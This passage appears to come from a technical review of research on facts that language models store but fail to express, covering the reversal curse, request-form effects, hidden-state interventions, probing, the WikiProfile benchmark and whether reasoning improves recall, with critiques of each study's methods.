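A different training objective can have a similar effect without reversed text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two kinds of fill-in training on four reversal tests. Reversal worked only if the training had at some point required the model to predict the entity that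 the reverse question asks for. Their probes suggested that the model stores the two directions as separate entries, so success at reversal doesn't show that it has learned a single fact it can use in both directions.

If that is right, these methods store the fact a second time, under a second key, rather than restoring access to the copy the model already had. A failed reverse question is then poor evidence that a model has lost a fact, since it may never have had the reverse entry.

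### Learning how to answer before learning the fact

In the biography experiments, a model usually learned its facts and the ways of expressing them from the same text. To separate the two, Jang and colleagues invented 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals and trained Pythia-410M, a small open model with 410 million weights, in two stages.

The first stage used 1,000 of the pairs. One copy of the model saw them in five request forms: a statement ("The capital of A is B."), a label ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B."). The other copy saw the same pairs only as statements, with the same total amount of text. In the second stage, both copies trained on identical text, which presented the other 1,000 pairs only as statements. Any difference in how well they could then retrieve the new capitals had to come from the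 first stage.

Jang and colleagues tested 300 of the new capitals in several forms and repeated the experiment with eight random seeds. The percentages below are the share of capitals each model generated exactly.

| Request | Trained first on statements only | Trained first on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
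| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Only the first of these requests had appeared word for word in either stage. Both models had learned the capitals from the same sentences, but when given the list form, "- Capital of X:", one failed every time and the other almost never failed.

The failing model had learned the capitals about as well as the other model. After the trained statement, both gave the right capital about the same probability, with about the same lead over the best wrong answer. Jang and colleagues extended the second stage, which trained on statements, from 1,200 to 4,800 updates. Accuracy on the list form stayed at 0.0% with every seed, as it did when they trained more slowly.

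The model does not need correct facts to learn a request form. In one version of the first stage, the answer for every country was another country's capital. After the usual second stage, accuracy on the list form was 63.9%. In another version, the first stage was about currencies, and accuracy on capitals was 90.0%. These versions used fewer forms and different amounts of text, so the gap between them and the main result is hard to interpret. Both accuracies are still far above zero, though neither version of the first stage could have taught the model any of the capitals in the test.

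A few examples during the second stage also helped. When 5% of the new facts appeared in all five forms, accuracy on the list form rose to 38.1% for facts that had appeared only as statements, and when 20% did, it rose to 74.4%. Giving 5% of the facts as paraphrased statements instead had almost no effect (0.3%), so varied wording alone was not enough.

### Changing one hidden state

Most of the difficulty came from the last few words of the request. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the failing model's accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request had little effect. Jang and colleagues therefore looked at the hidden state at the last position before the answer.

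They ran the list request on the failing model and, in an early layer, replaced that one hidden state with the state from the trained statement about the same country. This raised accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap, putting the list request's state into the statement, reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name instead had no effect.

A state taken from "The capital of X is" might already contain the capital, in which case the swap would have supplied the answer. Jang and colleagues checked this by taking the state from a statement about a different country, and accuracy was still 95.1%. Accuracy was 94.6% with a state from a request for a currency, and 0.0% with a random state of the same size. The answer must therefore have come from the weights rather than the swapped state, as a claim about hidden facts requires.

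At the bottom layer, swapping the state is the same as replacing the colon with "is", and much of the effect a few layers higher also comes from that word. At the fourth layer, a state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4% of answers, but by the sixth it restored hardly any. By then, the state had to come from a request about a country, though not necessarily the right one. In the three-step account of recall, this looks like a failure at the last step. The information about the country is available, but the final position is in the wrong state to extract the capital.

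Jang and colleagues repeated the second stage of training on the model that had seen only statements, using the same sentences. This time, while the model was learning each new fact, they shifted the hidden state before the answer toward the state that other request forms produce. They computed the shift from the older facts and stopped applying it after training.

Tested normally, the model now completed "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% without the shift and 10.0% with a random shift of the same size. The researchers had not used that prompt form to teach the new facts or to compute the shift. Presumably the answers became linked to a wider range of states, so more prompts could retrieve them. Whatever the mechanism, a model's state while it learns a fact affects which questions later retrieve it.

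These experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion weights, and nearly all of the facts were fictional. Results also depended on the model. After training on statements alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered the list form correctly 60.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% for a Pythia model of similar size and 4.8% for Llama-3.2-1B. A random shift during training raised Qwen's accuracy on "The capital of X:" from 48.2% to 72.2%, while the targeted shift raised it to 99.3%. Jang and colleagues expect the effect to vary with what a model has already learned about request forms. A large commercial model has seen far more of these forms, so it is unlikely to fail completely on one as simple as a list entry, but it may still have learned rare facts in only one or two forms.

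### Facts a model can recite but not use

Some questions require a model to work out the answer from a stored fact. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, a model that could give almost everyone's birth date was asked whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, it was right 75.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it wrote down the month first, it was right 94.2% of the time. The same model often failed when asked for only the birth year. The year came after the month and day in the training text, and the model apparently needed to produce those first.

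In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure the Knowing–Using Gap. They chose real but obscure facts from a biomedical database and an academic one, so that the models could answer at most about 6% of the questions before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six models, each with 1 to 8 billion weights, on 1,000 facts at a time.

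One pair of facts was that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question asked which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo, so the model had to find the gene and then the drug. The models recalled 97% to nearly 100% of the individual facts, but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of these two-step questions. They correctly answered 77% to 98% of questions about what two entities had in common. The answers to those questions had already been answers to questions in training.

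Dai and colleagues argue that the new fact is in the wrong layers for two-step reasoning. This reasoning seems to depend on the middle layers, but the hidden states that contain the fact in usable form are in early or late ones. To test this, they copied the hidden state at the first entity's name from one layer to another within the same question, which adds no outside information. Accuracy on two-step biomedical questions rose from 7.8% to 44.0% for the smallest Qwen model and at least doubled for every model.

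Dai and colleagues call the 44.0% an upper bound. A question counted as recovered if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 28 layers has 784 pairs. When they inserted the state of an unrelated entity as a control, accuracy reached only 15.0%. But the control kept each state in its original layer, which gave it only 28 chances per question, so luck may explain more of the 44.0% than the comparison suggests. A test that took the state from the memorized single-step question instead provides stronger support. The same pairs of layers tended to work, as one would expect if the copied state contained the learned fact.

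They also turned the idea into a training method, which avoids the problem of many attempts. During fine-tuning, an extra penalty pulls the entity's hidden state in a middle layer toward its state in a later layer. The model trains only on single facts, and nobody intervenes during the test. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in one Qwen model, from 9.6% to 18.7% in another, and by about a fifth in two Llama models. The improvement appeared in every run, and recall of the single facts changed little. But even the best of these models failed more than 80% of the questions, so moving the fact to the middle layers solves only part of the problem.

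Recall was nearly perfect, so weak learning is an unlikely explanation here as well. But Dai and colleagues trained each fact with a single question and tested recall with that same question, so some of the facts may have been tied to its wording, like the employers in the single biographies. The two-step question would then fail because the first fact was never reachable from any other wording, and we would not need a rearrangement of layers to explain the failure.

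Giving a model the intermediate answer to a two-step question can show whether it fails because it can't retrieve that answer. *Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026) tried this with facts written into a memory module attached to a language model. The model answered 13 of 50 two-step questions correctly on its own and 27 when the prompt included the intermediate answer. Failure to retrieve that answer therefore explains some of the errors, but the model still got 23 questions wrong even with the intermediate answer supplied.

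## How much do current models hold that they fail to say?

The experiments with invented facts, most of them on small models, don't show how often the large models that people use fail to express real facts they have stored. Developers keep the weights of most of these large models private, so tests have to rely on what the models write.

Calderon and colleagues built a test of this kind, called WikiProfile, with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave it to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, all dating from 2025. Stronger models have since replaced the best of them.

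### Completing a passage and answering a question

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Wikipedia's article on the band names the other three musicians and then continues "along with bassist". Two of the ten questions use the article up to that point. One asks the model to continue the text, and the other replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about who the bassist was. Developers usually train models on Wikipedia, so both prompts resemble the text from which a model probably learned the fact.

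Four more questions leave out the passage. Two ask for the bassist in different words. Calderon and colleagues call these direct questions, because the answer comes second in the original text. The other two are reverse questions, which ask for the band that Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the responses. With *c* correct and *i* incorrect responses, a question's grade is

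*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

This leaves out the few responses that were only partly right or gave no answer. The two definitions are then:

- A model encodes a fact if *g* is above 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the passage.
- A model knows a fact if *g* is above 0.5 for all four open questions without the passage.

The figures below are for models that answered immediately. Letting them reason first improves recall. The last column divides the second by the first.

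| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known | Share of encoded facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | 66.4% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 61% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4% | 36.2% | 47% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3% | 0.9% | 6% |

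Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%, but 26% and 34% of all the facts, respectively, were encoded but not known. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models get facts wrong mainly because they fail to recall them, and rarely because they did not encode them.

Across the four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while the share that were encoded but not known rose from about 14% to 40%. Calderon and colleagues infer that scaling adds facts without necessarily making them easier to reach, but access also improved in these models. The last column of the table shows that 47% of encoded facts were known in the largest model, compared with only 6% in the smallest. The number of unrecalled facts grew because the larger models had encoded so many more.

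These rates also depend on which facts are tested. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, and developers tend to prioritize it in training. A model could encode 98% of the facts in Wikipedia and a much smaller share of those in specialist databases or local newspapers.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rule?

A fact counts as encoded after one success in two, but as known only after four successes in four. That difference would create a gap even if the passage gave no help at all. Suppose that every question, with or without the passage, succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Then

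probability of at least one success in two = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

probability of four successes in four = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

GPT-5's actual rates were 95% and 62%, so a model with no special difficulty in answering questions could produce a similar result.

Questions about the same fact aren't independent, and the separate results for each direction allow a better estimate. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. If success in one direction were independent of success in the other, we would expect 0.829 × 0.74, or 61%. The failures in the two directions therefore overlap only a little more than they would by chance, and a rule that requires success in both directions counts nearly all of them.

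GPT-5 missed 17% of its encoded facts in the direct direction, 26% in the reverse direction and 35% in at least one, which implies that it missed about 8% in both. It could reliably answer questions about the other 92% in at least one direction.

Without the reverse questions, the gap for GPT-5 falls from 35% of encoded facts to 17%. That 17% still includes facts for which only one of two wordings fails. A single direct question fails for an average of 9% to 17% of encoded facts, depending on how much those failures overlap. So at least half of the original gap, and possibly as much as three-quarters, comes from requiring the model to answer several questions about each fact correctly.

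The remaining cases are still evidence of access failure, because GPT-5 produced these facts when given the passage but not when asked a plain question. The figures don't establish that the passage made the difference, since an unreliable model would also succeed on some prompts and fail on others. Comparing a direct question with the same question placed after the passage would be more informative.

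Calderon and colleagues compared the two wordings of each question in 104 statistical tests, across all the models, and found no significant difference. But these tests compare overall success rates, so they would not detect a case where each wording succeeds for 90% of the facts but the two fail on entirely different facts, leaving only 80% that succeed with both. The result does suggest that large models handle ordinary rephrasing better than the small models that could recite a capital but not complete a list entry.

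The paper's other checks support the individual grades. When the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.99, so that every graded response had to be correct, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, so a few lucky samples can't explain the result. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. Accepting partly correct answers only raised the share of facts that GPT-5 knew from 61.8% to 63.4%.

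Flawed questions could have a small effect. Calderon and colleagues examined 50 facts on which three out of four strong models had failed, and found errors in three of those facts. Under the all-four rule, one bad question is enough to make a fact count as unknown. None of the checks varies that rule, which affects the size of the gap more than anything they tested.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

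A correct completion might be a good guess. The passages average 116 words and narrow down the possible answers, as the category names did in the word-list experiment. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude easy cases. For example, they told the model that selected the facts to reject "South Africa" as an answer when the text had just placed an airline's headquarters in Johannesburg.

The same instructions recommended "tennis player" as the missing phrase in a sentence that describes Liam Broady as a British professional. A model that had never encountered Broady could guess from a short list of sports and sometimes be right. Later steps removed almost two-thirds of the candidate answers, but the example shows that an answer made specific by its passage can still be guessed.

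The smallest Gemma model is a partial control. It received the same passages and succeeded on only 14% of the facts, so most of the answers were not obvious. But larger models both store more facts and guess better, so we can't infer from the small model's score how often GPT-5 would guess correctly. Passages about events after a model's training ended would be a better control, because the model could complete them only by guessing.

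Even when a correct completion isn't a guess, the model may have linked the Wikipedia fact to most of the preceding text and not to the subject's name alone, as happened with the single invented biographies. WikiProfile would correctly count such a fact as encoded, since the weights supplied the answer. But no plain question would retrieve it, and changing how the model answers questions might not help.

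### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues conclude that strong models have usually stored rare facts but have trouble recalling them. They compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it knew 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. These results count against the usual explanation for why models do worse on obscure subjects, which is that they never learned the facts.

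This is right in absolute numbers. Out of 100 rare facts, Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode between five and six, and encoded about 35 others but failed to recall them. But comparing the 5-point gap in encoding with the 21-point gap in recall exaggerates the contrast. Encoding rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference in points, and rare facts were eleven times as likely as popular ones not to be encoded (5.5% compared with 0.5%). Requiring correct answers to all four questions also widens the recall gap. If success on the direct pair of questions were independent of success on the reverse pair, a difference of about 12 points on each pair would produce a 21-point difference on all four.

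When models had to produce the answer themselves, every one except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. When the questions came with four options, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse version, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

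A correct multiple-choice answer doesn't establish that a model has stored the link the question asks about, because the options supply the answer. Suppose a model can name Bobby Paterson as the bassist when given the band Love and Money, but can't name the band when given Paterson. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can start from that name, recall Paterson, and recognize the right answer without having stored any link from him to the band.

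The prompts for encoding don't help to decide between these explanations because they test only the direct order, in which the text names the band first. Calderon and colleagues didn't write passage versions of the reverse questions because the passage often contains the answer. A fact can therefore count as encoded because the model learned the direct link, and as unknown because of the reverse link, which the model may never have learned. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison without limiting it to encoded facts, and when they repeated it separately for each type of answer. These results show that the pattern is robust, but not that the model learned the reverse link.

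### Scoring candidate answers from hidden states

Researchers who have access to a model's weights can look for unexpressed facts without relying on a passage. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. They take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, score both answers, and calculate

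*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

*K* is 1 if every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. The result depends on the scoring method, and Gekhman and colleagues distinguish two kinds. External methods use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. Internal methods can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

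average *K* with an internal method > average *K* with the best external method + Δ

The margin Δ excludes differences too small to be statistically significant.

The first of three external methods uses the probability that the model would generate the answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. The third shows the model the question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of a positive reply. The internal method uses a probe that reads a hidden state after the model has processed the question and answer, and estimates whether the answer is correct.

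For example, Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, was asked which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. It gave "BMW", which has an engine also called the B58, a probability of 76%. Two of the six candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, so *K* was 0.375. Asking the model to check each answer gave 0.625, and the probe gave 1. The probe's estimate for its top answer, "Volvo Buses", was only 46.5%, but *K* depends only on the order of the answers.

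Gekhman and colleagues applied this to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They chose these because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They generated 1,000 answers to each question by random sampling, and added the official answer if it was not among them.

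The probe had a higher average *K* than any external method for all three models and all four relations. Its average advantage over the best external method was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the official answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that no other wording of the correct answer had appeared and that the official answer had a probability below 1%.

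Chance is unlikely to explain this. Each spouse question had roughly 200 different wrong candidates, so a random ranking would put the right answer first about once in 200 questions. The probe also can't simply have favored answers the model was likely to generate, because the model almost never generated these.

But the comparison between internal and external methods was uneven, because the probe was trained on 2,000 questions with labeled answers and the external methods had no training. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of those questions, so the probe could not have memorized the answers. It could still have learned what correct answers to these four kinds of question tend to look like in the hidden states. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers like this probe carry over only to tasks that require similar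 skills, which suggests that they don't detect correctness in general.

The size of the gap also depends on how good the external methods are. The definition refers to the best of all possible external methods, but the study could test only three. Asking the model to check an answer beat the other two in every case and is much of the reason Llama's gap is small. A better way of asking might reduce the gap further, though a better probe could increase it, since Gekhman and colleagues tried only one type.

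All of these methods also test recognition, because the researchers supply the candidate answers. When the probe had to choose among answers that the models had generated themselves, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when the official answer was always on the list. Most of the potential gain therefore required someone who already knew the answer to make sure it was on the list. It is debatable whether a model knows a fact that it can recognize but not produce.

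### Looking for the answer among likely tokens

Another approach is to look at the tokens a model ranks just below the one it chooses. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while also assigning a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer. Their measure, Hits@*k*, is

Hits@*k* = questions with a correct token among the *k* highest logits / all questions

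Early work found that BERT often had the right word in its top ten or hundred. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested nine newer models on questions about general knowledge, films and books. On general questions about the most popular subjects, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 answered only 9.8% correctly, but the right answer was in its top 5 for 48.3% of questions (Hits@5) and in its top 100 for 90.5% (Hits@100). (Their text gives 57.9% for Hits@5, which doesn't match their detailed results.) They conclude that the models have stored far more than they express.

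This evidence is weakened by a loose matching rule. Most answers are longer than one token, so Tao and colleagues accept any token that shares at least three consecutive characters with the correct answer. Under this rule, "the" matches "Netherlands" and "ing" matches "Washington". With 100 tokens to choose from, many questions will produce a match by chance.

Several of the results look more like accidental matches than stored facts. Qwen2 with 1.5 billion weights answered 1.2% of the popular general questions correctly but had a Hits@100 of 75.3%. Llama 3's score fell only from 90.5% for popular subjects to 87.1% for obscure ones. On popular books, its 8-billion-weight version scored 67.8% and its 70-billion-weight version 44.2%, although the larger model should normally store more. Hits@*k* and accuracy rank the models differently, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that Hits@*k*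 measures something accuracy misses. Scoring each question against the answer to a different question would show how much of the Hits@*k* score comes from chance.

Tao and colleagues suspected that telling the models to reply "unsure" if they didn't know had suppressed correct answers. In a second experiment in the same paper, they removed "unsure", empty strings and similar tokens from the list of candidates, took the most likely remaining token, and let the model continue from there. For Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, accuracy on popular general questions rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, the largest gain for any model. Mistral's accuracy on the same questions rose only from 16.5% to 16.7%.

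Some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses, since the procedure forces a model to attempt questions it would otherwise decline. Even counting these, the gains are far smaller than the gap between accuracy and Hits@100. The failures that the procedure corrects also have a different cause from those in WikiProfile. When "unsure" ranks first and the right name second, the model has retrieved the answer, but the instruction to be cautious keeps the model from giving it.

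### Rare correct answers and later learning

If a model gives the right answer once in 50 attempts, it may have guessed, or the weights may hold a weak trace of the fact. One way to tell is to test whether the rare success predicts how quickly the model learns the fact in later training, as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) did in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on the official codes for medical terms. For example, the code for ataxia is HP:0001251 in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of about 19,000 physical and medical traits. The model gave the right code for only 22 of 800 terms from this list when it always chose the most likely token. The researchers then sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one answer was right.

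Next, they fine-tuned the model on all 800 pairs for 20 epochs, or complete passes through the training data, and tested it after each one. The model learned the codes it had latent knowledge of after an average of 2.9 epochs and the others after an average of 11.4. By the end it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. Within the first group, it learned codes faster if they had appeared in at least 10% of the samples.

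Common codes might be both easier to guess and easier to learn. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi therefore controlled for how often each term and code appear in medical papers, and for how many diseases the list associates with the term. Latent knowledge was still the strongest predictor of learning, with a hazard ratio of 2.6. At a given point in training, the model was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a code it had latent knowledge of as one it did not, other things being equal. This ratio is an average, because the advantage changed during training.

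These results make it unlikely that the rare correct answers were only luck, since luck would not predict the speed of learning. But they don't show that the complete fact was already stored. The right code may have started with a higher logit and so needed less training to reach first place. The study also covers one model and one unusual type of fact, an arbitrary number attached to a name.

In a further experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the model on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology, a similar list for genes and proteins, and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. Over 20 epochs, the model got 22 of these (5.8%) right at least once, and it was far more likely to do so for codes with latent knowledge. The hazard ratio was 13.7, with a wide plausible range of about 4 to 43 because there were so few cases. Since the training never included these codes, at least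 some of them were probably in the weights before it began.

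## Can reasoning or further training reach facts that direct questions miss?

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps in mathematics, where each step follows from earlier ones, but it also improves answers to questions that need only one fact, such as where Oasis gave its first concert. This is surprising because such questions have no steps to work out, and the reasoning adds no information from outside the weights.

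The text a model writes becomes part of its input, so it changes the hidden state that determines the answer. In key-value terms, reasoning might give the model a better key for retrieving the fact.

### Which facts reasoning recovers

Calderon and colleagues ran WikiProfile, their test of facts from Wikipedia, with reasoning turned on and off. In models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, but only 5% to 20% of those that the models did not seem to have encoded. Even with reasoning, the strongest models had encoded but failed to recall 11% to 12% of all the facts.

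Reasoning helped most where recall had been weakest. It raised the share of encoded facts that Gemini 3 Pro could recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

But rare facts and reverse questions also had more room for improvement. Reasoning recovered about 55% of the rare facts that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but failed to recall, compared with 73% of the popular ones, so rare facts are still harder to recover by this measure. For GPT-5, the shares were similar for direct questions (about 70%) and reverse ones (about 73%).

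A model can also use reasoning to answer a reverse question when it has not stored the reverse link. To find the band that Bobby Paterson formed, it can list Scottish bands of the 1980s and recall the bassist of each until it reaches Love and Money. The list provides candidates, as a multiple-choice question would, so the model needs only the direct link from the band to Paterson.

### Better recall, inference or more varied answers

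Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for the gains. Reasoning might make a model's answers more varied, so that at least one is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve the answer itself.

More varied answers would help a model to be right occasionally, but not consistently. Calderon and colleagues used the eight answers to each question to estimate how many questions a model would get right at least once in eight attempts, at least twice, and so on. In most of the models trained to reason, reasoning raised all of these numbers, which variety alone can't explain. The Gemma 3 models were only prompted to reason, not trained to. With reasoning, the larger ones became more likely to be right occasionally but less likely to be right consistently, as we would expect if their answers had only become more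 varied.

Inference is harder to rule out. A model might know that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk, and name the club as the site of the band's first concert without having stored that fact. Calderon and colleagues consider better recall the simpler explanation, because the questions need only one fact and reasoning mostly recovers encoded facts. They acknowledge that inference could also explain the recovery of encoded facts, since a model that has stored one fact about Oasis has probably stored others from which to infer it. Encoded facts also include some for which the model already passed three of the four questions and needed only a small improvement.

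### Extra computation

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why reasoning helps models recall facts. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions with simple templates from EntityQuestions. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct.

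Reasoning raised pass@*k* for every model on both sets, and the advantage often grew with *k*. On SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score at some values of *k*. More varied answers would also raise pass@*k*, so this result doesn't by itself show better recall. Reasoning did not help more on questions labeled as needing several steps or reasoning than on simple ones, though too few questions had those labels for a precise comparison.

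The researchers tested whether the content of the reasoning matters by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode didn't account for all of the improvement.

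Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer. Each layer computes a hidden state for every additional token, and the model can attend to these states when it produces its answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler was about 2,048 tokens long and then declined.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports a similar effect in models with public weights. When asked to add two numbers that it had to recall, Kimi K2 improved from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens between the question and the answer. Filler before the question did not help, which makes sense because those positions can't process a question that comes later. But the extra computation may have helped with the addition instead of the recall.

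### Related facts as cues

Reasoning about a factual question mostly consists of candidate answers, related facts and plans for a search, and rarely looks like a step-by-step derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the related facts act as cues, much as category names helped the students recall words from their lists. They call this factual priming.

To test the idea, they used a language model to extract the facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning and remove any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then turned reasoning off and gave Gemini the remaining facts with the question. Gemini did much better than it did with meaningless text of similar length, and recovered most of the gain in pass@*k* that full reasoning had produced.

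In one example, the researchers asked the model for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the list without the tenth king, and it again answered Birendra. When they replaced the list with meaningless text, it named the seventh king. The list may have primed the model to retrieve the tenth name, but it also ruled out nine wrong answers, so this example doesn't clearly separate the two effects.

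The filter also left in some of the answers, because it removed only statements that explicitly connected the answer to the question. The correct name could still appear as a candidate or in another context. In those cases, the model's task was closer to recognition than to recall, but the name still came from the model's own weights, because the model had written it while reasoning.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that recalled facts account for most of the benefit of reasoning, which may be true over many attempts but not for a single one. In another of their comparisons, ordinary reasoning averaged 27.9% accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If these figures are comparable with those for the repeated meaningless sentence, that sentence produced more than three-quarters of the gain on a single attempt.

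### False facts in the reasoning

A model can also recall false facts while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check every fact that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

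Harder questions could lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. For each question, they plotted accuracy on attempts with false facts against accuracy on attempts with only true ones. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on one set of questions and 0.86 on the other. They interpret a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts reduce accuracy.

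This evidence is weaker than it looks, because random error can also flatten a fitted line, and some of the accuracies came from as few as ten attempts. The researchers also did not insert false facts to test whether they cause wrong answers, so an attempt that starts badly might produce both a false fact and a wrong answer without one causing the other.

Reasoning sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared answers with and without reasoning on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. For Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, reasoning corrected the answers to 11.74% of the questions and made the answers to 7.50% wrong, a net gain of about 4 points. A model that answers incorrectly after reasoning may therefore have been able to retrieve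 the fact without it.

Longer reasoning is not reliably better, either. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models and found no consistent improvement in accuracy for most. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much, but its score barely changed. Another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, gave more wrong answers when it reasoned longer on SimpleQA, the set from which SimpleQA-Verified was drawn, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, it went from suggesting that an event happened "maybe in 2005" to expressing fair confidence in that date, without having retrieved any real evidence. These results are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues, because some reasoning can be better than none even if more adds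 little.

### What a recovered answer shows about storage

Zhao and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that reasoning can't add information about arbitrary facts. These are facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, that a model can't infer from anything else it knows. Reasoning only processes what is already in the question and the weights, so if it makes a model better than chance at recalling arbitrary facts, the information must have been in the weights already.

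Most real facts are not arbitrary in this sense. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025), models had to choose the right description for a medical code. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 by 23.7 points when both were asked for only the answer. The gap fell to 7.5 points when both were prompted to work through the hierarchy of codes first.

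Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 had stored the missing knowledge but could not retrieve it. However, a model might have stored only that codes beginning with 57 concern the urinary system. That could be enough to pick the right description of code 57.95, replacing a urinary catheter, from four options.

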